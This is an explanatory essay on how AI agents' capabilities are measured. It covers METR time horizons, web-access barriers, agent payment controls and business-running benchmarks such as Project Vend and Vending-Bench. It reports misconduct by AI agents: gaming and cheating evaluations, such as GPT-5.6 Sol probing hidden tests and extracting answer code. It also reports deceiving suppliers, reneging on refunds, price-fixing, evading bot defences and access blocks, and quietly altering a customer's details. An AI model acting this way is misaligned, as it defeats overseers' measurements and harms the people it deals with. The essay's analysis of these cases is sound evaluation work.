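The agent would therefore fail more than half the time. This assumes that it never corrects a mistake. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × (1 − *r*), and the chance of success becomes:

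(1 − 0.02 × (1 − *r*))⁴⁰

Repairing half of the errors raises success to 67%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 92%. Better recovery can help as much as better accuracy. An agent that is 98% accurate and repairs half its errors succeeds as often as one that is 99% accurate and repairs none.

One ClawBench task involved an insurance form of about 40 screens. The open-weight model Qwen 3.5 submitted the form after recovering from two errors. When the site rejected a date, the model entered it another way, and when the site rejected a Canadian postcode, the model switched to an American one. The new postcode was good enough for the test, but a real customer would want to know about the change, because the price of insurance can depend on the address.

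In both cases the site indicated that something was wrong. An agent that copies the wrong figure from a screenshot may get no such signal, so it may not notice and correct the error. Agents also cannot easily undo a submitted order.

Repeating the whole task helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 45% chance of success, would give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, but the same agent tends to make the same mistakes. For four models in the office tests, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong every time. For purchases, someone would also have to make sure that two successful attempts did not produce two orders.

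### Barriers outside the model

A more accurate model would still run into logins, identity checks and bot defences. If the user has not signed in, an agent needs a password or has to pause while the user takes over. Some sites tie an account to a real person by sending a code to a phone or asking for an identity document. An agent has no phone or identity document of its own, though in 2026 one test agent tried to obtain a phone number and an email account.

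CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, stop agents more directly. *BrowserArena*, a platform that compares agents on tasks submitted by users, identified them as one of three recurring causes of failure, along with pop-up banners and going directly to a web address. Other defences analyse visitors' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that agents typed unnaturally and lacked the mouse movements a person would make. Some agents then wasted effort retrying. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones, partly because it kept trying to get past bot checks.

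These obstacles make benchmark scores harder to interpret. ClawBench generally fails a run if an outside obstacle prevents the agent from finishing, so its 33.3% score measures capability and access together. It also leaves out tasks that required phone codes or government identification, so the score doesn't cover some of the strictest barriers. *Fara-1.5* (2026), by contrast, ran every task through a hosted browser service, then reran without the service any that had failed because of blocking. This brings the score closer to measuring capability, but it makes the agent look more dependable than it would be for a user whose session a site blocks.

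A tester could separate the causes of failure by having a person clear the obstacle, such as a login or a CAPTCHA, and hand the browser back. If the agent then finishes the task, access was the problem, but if it orders the wrong item, the problem is its capability. If the agent leaves a payment unfinished, the tester would also need to check whether the product limits the agent's autonomy by deliberately leaving that step to the user, as some products do.

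Restrictions on an agent's network access sometimes affect its results. Pakzad (2026), in *Three AI Agents, Two Countries, and One Very Uneven World Wide Web*, asked three agents to update a World Bank database of how governments buy goods and services. Claude Opus 5.5 could not load the live country profiles, because the portal built them with a script and the network policy of Claude's sandbox blocked the data file. Claude asked Pakzad to upload the page, and when she skipped the question, it used another World Bank source with data from 2018, although the portal showed a profile from 2022. A reader of the finished spreadsheet could easily have blamed the outdated data on the model's research skills instead of the network policy.

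When a site returned an error that denied access, Opus 4.6 sometimes retrieved an old copy of the page from the Wayback Machine, an internet archive. Jang and colleagues list this among the model's strengths, but in their ethics statement they also describe it as a way to bypass access restrictions. The workaround would be harmless if the server had malfunctioned, but more questionable if the owner had meant to keep agents out.

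### Identifying agents and limiting what they spend

The AI Agent Index found no established standards for how agents should behave on the web, and found that developers had explicitly designed some agents to bypass bot protection and imitate human browsing. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their behaviour, their network address and the name their software sends. But any program can send a false name, and an agent running in the user's own browser has the same network address as the user.

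Web Bot Auth, a newer method, identifies agents by cryptographic signatures. The company that operates an agent publishes a public key and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key. The website, or a security company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signature. OpenAI has used such signatures for ChatGPT's agent. A valid signature shows who operates the agent, but the site's owner still decides whether to let it in. Identified agents are easier to block, so a company that expects refusal has a reason not to identify its agent.

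Payment companies also need to know that a person authorised an agent's purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. Users can sign a mandate for the exact contents of a basket if they are present, or sign one in advance that sets conditions, such as a maximum price, if they will be away. Stripe, a payments company, issues tokens that work only with one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time, so the agent never needs the card number.

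An office manager could use such a token to let an agent spend up to $1,500 at one restaurant before Friday. The token would block a $1,600 charge but allow a $1,400 charge for a dinner on the wrong evening. It limits how much an error can cost but doesn't make errors less likely, so the manager still has to check the booking.

An agent able to complete a task on a website may still need the site owner's permission, even if it has the customer's. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept using it on the site after Amazon objected. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding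 it likely to succeed in showing that a customer's permission does not replace Amazon's own. An appeals court then paused the order.

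## The length of task an agent can finish alone

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gives agents self-contained tasks, mainly in programming, inside a test environment. This avoids most of the ambiguity of testing on live websites, where an agent may fail to complete a purchase because of the model or the site's defences. METR measures the difficulty of each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

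METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its chart of models' horizons against their release dates spread well beyond specialists. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The chart measures only the length of tasks that models can finish, but according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists have used it to claim that AI will soon match most human skills, and people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence of coming disaster.

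### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people doing the tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For example, if two people finish in two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

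Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR picks a harness, adjusts it on a small practice set, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Software scores the results, and reviewers check for cheating before METR finalizes the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

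P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

In this formula, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length counts the same, whether from one hour to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

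Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. A 24-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 33%. For a 6-hour task it is about 67%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon lies *d* doublings below 12 hours, where:

0.7 × *d* = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so *d* ≈ 1.98

12 hours ÷ 2^1.98 ≈ 3 hours

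An agent with a "12-hour horizon" would therefore fail about one in five three-hour tasks.

Recent models have flatter curves than this one, so their 80% horizons are shorter still in proportion. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
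| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the same 50% horizon as the agent in the example, but its 80% horizon is only 70 minutes. The choice of threshold can also change which model ranks higher. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap so much that neither ordering is certain.

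An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it had measured at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed group.

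### How much the trend depends on the tasks

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR also revised 53 tasks, in many cases because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old tasks and 2.3 times with the new ones.

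METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long people would take on the other 26. The long tasks have the most influence on the horizons of the strongest models, so those horizons depend in large part on these estimates.

The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. With estimates lower for older models and higher for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

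These differences have a large effect on forecasts that extend the trend. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 7-fold at 131 days and about 17-fold at 89 days. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it added them without a strict selection rule.

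The harness has a smaller effect. METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the old tasks in both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 in Inspect, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Each model's new horizon was within the interval around its old one, but o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher success rates in the old software.

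*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, took account of people who had tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it calculates a task's length. Including them raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest. METR describes a bias in the other direction. The people it times don't know the project beforehand, so they probably take longer than an expert would at work.

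Errors of this kind can shift the horizons a lot without changing the growth rate much. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon might then be 5 hours or 28. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. METR may, however, have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time. Testing that would require data METR has not released.

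METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about 60, so some of the fast growth after 2023 may have come from models moving through this easier range.

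METR draws an exponential trend because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That fairly describes the record so far, but METR also points out that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks almost the same as an exponential.

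### Why the suite cannot rank models above 16 hours

METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, as Metavert notes. If a model went from always failing one of those five to always passing it, its success rate on the group would rise by 20 percentage points. On a curve with a slope of 0.7, raising success at a given length from 50% to 70% makes the horizon 2.3 times as long. The fit also uses shorter tasks, which reduces this effect, but when a model passes nearly all of them, they give little information about where its success would start to fall. Two models could differ greatly on month-long projects and still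 get almost the same results on this suite.

*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues that a model's horizon could increase if it got the longest tasks right "by luck or overfitting". Overfitting here means that the model's training had prepared it for those tasks in particular. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes deliberate overfitting harder, but it can't rule out luck with so few long tasks.

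The suite became too easy sooner than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the forecast much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra counts 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably.

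In June 2026, METR ran a shorter test on a later model, Claude Mythos 5, using 38 of the hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested earlier had solved, and METR could not set the limit. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success.

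Agents have also completed some far longer projects outside the suite. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test built with the research group Epoch AI, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can finish versions that would take a person weeks. These projects suit agents unusually well because an agent can keep comparing its program's behaviour with the original's and correct any difference.

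### What cheating does to the measure

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, produced three very different time horizons from the same set of runs, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

Cheating here means raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about tests METR had concealed. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

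METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. This figure may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. If METR counts the same runs as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours, but finding the answer to a programming task does not show that an agent can write the program.

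Dropping the runs gives a horizon of about 71 hours, but the interval extends from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. The dropped runs are also not a random sample. Without them, METR had no results for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a decision about scoring. With a doubling time of 131 days, a difference that large equals about 20 months of progress. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

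It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable way to judge the model's risks in June. But if evaluators use the trend to estimate the abilities of a model they could not measure, that model can't later count as evidence that the trend continued.

The problem affects more than one model. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, found that at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, according to Metavert. METR wrote in its progress report that the agent in those runs had "hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated". If an agent seems to succeed in 60% of its long runs but 16% of those successes are illegitimate, its real success rate is about 50%. On a curve with a slope of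 0.7, this would make its horizon look nearly 50% longer than it should.

METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, has several people check each one, and rescores those that involved cheating. Cheating should therefore inflate a published horizon only where reviewers have missed it, and an agent that hid its cheating better would get a longer horizon. METR also believes that the wording of the task and of the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might find a different rate with the same model.

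The same report found that when tasks were hard, agents routinely went beyond what they were allowed to do, either to finish or to appear to finish. This suggests that cheating will be most common on the longest tasks, where METR already has the least data. It also suggests that agents mostly cheat to complete the task or raise their score, so the cheating is only weak evidence that they have a further aim.

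### What the number leaves out

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to 12 hours of unsupervised running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so records of how long agents run in real use measure something else. Metavert's page describes the horizon as how long an AI system can work before it needs a person, a reading METR rejects. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as the longest task a model can complete, which is also inaccurate, because a model sometimes completes tasks well above its 50% horizon and fails tasks well below it.

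The time horizon does not depend on what an agent is permitted to do, so it would stay the same if a company required approval for every command. METR also sets the goal of every task, so a long horizon does not show whether an agent would pursue a goal of its own or could keep itself running against its operators' wishes.

A horizon measured on programming tasks also can't be applied directly to other work, such as planning an event. In follow-up research, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so the same model might manage days of work in one field and minutes in another.

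Critics often object that 50% is far too low for useful work. METR publishes the 80% horizon partly for comparison, and replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. The example agent, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.7, would have a 99% horizon of under eight minutes, and a few faulty tasks could change that result completely. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, but that would not help someone who needs 99% reliability now.

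The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. They have clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and can be scored by software. METR agrees. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and in a later one, their success dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. For example, an agent's code might pass every test and still be too poorly organised to maintain.

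The people METR times also know less about a project than those who normally work on it. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as something a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. A colleague who knows the project might do it much faster, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to less than a day of that colleague's work.

Some companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which indicate roughly how large this gap is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of the same models' METR horizons. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment,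 and nine for Google.

Naam had to estimate the models' METR horizons from their scores on another index, because METR had not published measurements for those models. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses in a reply to critics. But even if the estimates were five times too high, a gap of more than sixfold would remain. The comparison is a good reason not to use METR's chart to predict how much office work a company can hand over, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

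Epoch AI found a similar gap with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

### Measurements since August 2026

As models became too capable for the suite to measure, METR turned to other tests. In September it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) had access for ten working days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five tasks can show particular strengths and weaknesses but are too few to estimate a time horizon.

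METR updated the horizon on 20 November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is well above the old suite's limit of 16 hours, and the doubling is slightly faster than the old suite's trend since 2023. However, most of the human times in the new suite are still estimates, which was the biggest source of doubt about the old one.

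The models did worse on tasks where software could not check the answer. One task was to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. However, they rated Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

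How developers train models is probably part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when software can check those results immediately, as it often can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

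Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds up the people who use it. Earlier in November, METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The study was heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

In a small experiment published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which adapts a language model to a new use. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

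This method still works when models become too strong for a set of pass-or-fail tasks, because participants can keep improving the program and nobody has to guess how long a person would take alone. But the pilot covered only one task and measured people and AI working together. A model could speed up a researcher considerably without being able to finish the job by itself.

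## Agents left to run a business or a project

A METR task ends when the agent submits its work, and the instructions explain what counts as success. Running a shop has no such end point, and if the owner tells an agent only to make a profit, the agent has to decide what to sell each week, whom to buy from and when to cut a price. An open-ended test differs from a fixed task in large part because the agent has to choose these subgoals itself.

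Mistakes also have longer effects. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark of agents that run vending machines, notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the agent makes them. An agent that orders 300 cans of a drink nobody wants has less to spend on a popular one a month later. By then, the order may have dropped out of the text the model can read at once, so the agent needs written records to work out why it is short of cash. It also has to deal with suppliers who overcharge and customers who ask for favours, and no error message appears when it gives too much away.

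### A real shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. It was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

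Claudius chose which goods to sell and set their prices. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its email tool could not send real emails, and the wholesaler it wrote to was Andon Labs, though nobody told Claudius this. Andon Labs' staff also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Staff easily talked it into discounts. After one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, Claudius announced that it would end the employee discount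 codes, but it brought them back within days.

Claudius's strangest failure began on 31 March, when it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. On the morning of 1 April, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal work only after it noticed the date and recorded a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security team explained everything as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not explain what had started the episode.

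For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. They also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. The report on this phase, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), shows that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. By December 2025 the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

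The newer models may account for only part of this improvement. Anthropic kept changing the tools and instructions during the same months, and staff had begun to tire of haggling. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

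A second agent, set up as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on Claudius's decisions.

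People still had to step in when the agents made mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on the chief executive's name, it accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to put the original agent back in charge.

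Anthropic also invited reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* to look for weaknesses. The agent in the newspaper's office started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism reports that these purchases ruined it financially. This was a harsher test than ordinary trade, because most shops don't have customers who are trying to bankrupt them. But anyone on the internet can write to an agent with a public email address, and some people would certainly try to bankrupt it.

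### A simulated year of trading

A simulated shop is better than a real one for comparing models because it can run many times under similar conditions. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), published by Andon Labs before the real shop opened, gave agents a simulated vending machine to run. Each job was simple, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. Agents forgot orders, misread delivery dates or fell into long, irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

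Andon Labs has since replaced this test with Vending-Bench 2, in which each agent starts with $500 and runs its machine for a simulated year. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists disruptions including late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat the agent. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent pays $2 a day for the machine's location and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with no user to answer the agent's questions. The agent can see only about a thousandth of its output at any moment, so it depends heavily on its notes.

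| Model | Average final balance | Share of what a good strategy could earn (about $63,000) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |

The top six scores come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), both from late September. The other three, from earlier in 2026, appear in TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The best score nearly doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but it is still only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy could earn in a year.

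Opus 5.5 finished about $1,900 behind the older Opus 5, although it does better on many other tests. Chance could explain the gap, because each model had so few runs and the leaderboard gives a margin of about $2,100 either side of Opus 5's average.

Profits may also differ because some models are more willing to cheat than others. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September tests deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it. In a version of the test with competing agents, it also agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water.

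The agent's instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to end with as much money as possible. Cheating a supplier serves that goal, so it is weak evidence that the agent has an aim of its own. But it shows that a high balance is a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. A real supplier could refuse further orders or sue, and the company that deployed the agent would have to deal with the consequences.

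### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests a broader set of skills than running a vending machine requires. It measures whether agents can complete the kinds of projects that clients pay freelancers to do online, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After checking 550 projects and adding some from other sources, they kept 240. Each has a written brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9. The average price was $633, though half cost $200 or less.

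The agent receives the brief and the files, and has to plan and finish the project without speaking to a client. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which most of the judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each result and agreed 94.4% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the agents' work failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

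In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. Nearly half of all results were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. A common fault was a video much too short, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Many agents could not check their own work, especially when that meant watching a video or playing a game. The agents did best on sound editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

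By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has the same top three. Earlier that month, the newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Newer models have come out since July, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

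The test conditions changed between the two rounds, as well as the models. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50 in the 2026 round, or to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when the job needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this loop especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

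Critic agents can miss flaws that people catch. When the organisers tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to see this, and current agents are weak at operating such programs. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress.

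Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the agents, so the organisers could not calculate a time horizon like METR's. Agents finished some digital art in minutes but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The index leaves out much of a freelancer's job, so even a score of 100% would not show that an AI could do all of it. It excludes projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, and those whose results take a long time to judge. A freelancer also has to find clients, notice when a brief makes no sense, and get paid. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reach a similar conclusion about this index and two others. They expect progress on these tests to track real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

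### Several agents with one goal

The AI Village puts agents into much less controlled conditions. Sage, a non-profit, started it in April 2025 with four agents. Each had its own computer and access to the public internet, and they shared a group chat. The public could watch them work. Sage gave the agents a common goal, and they had to divide up the work themselves.

The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. Next, Sage asked them to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. In June 2025, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco for the event. These were early models, so the results are a poor guide to what a similar group could do now.

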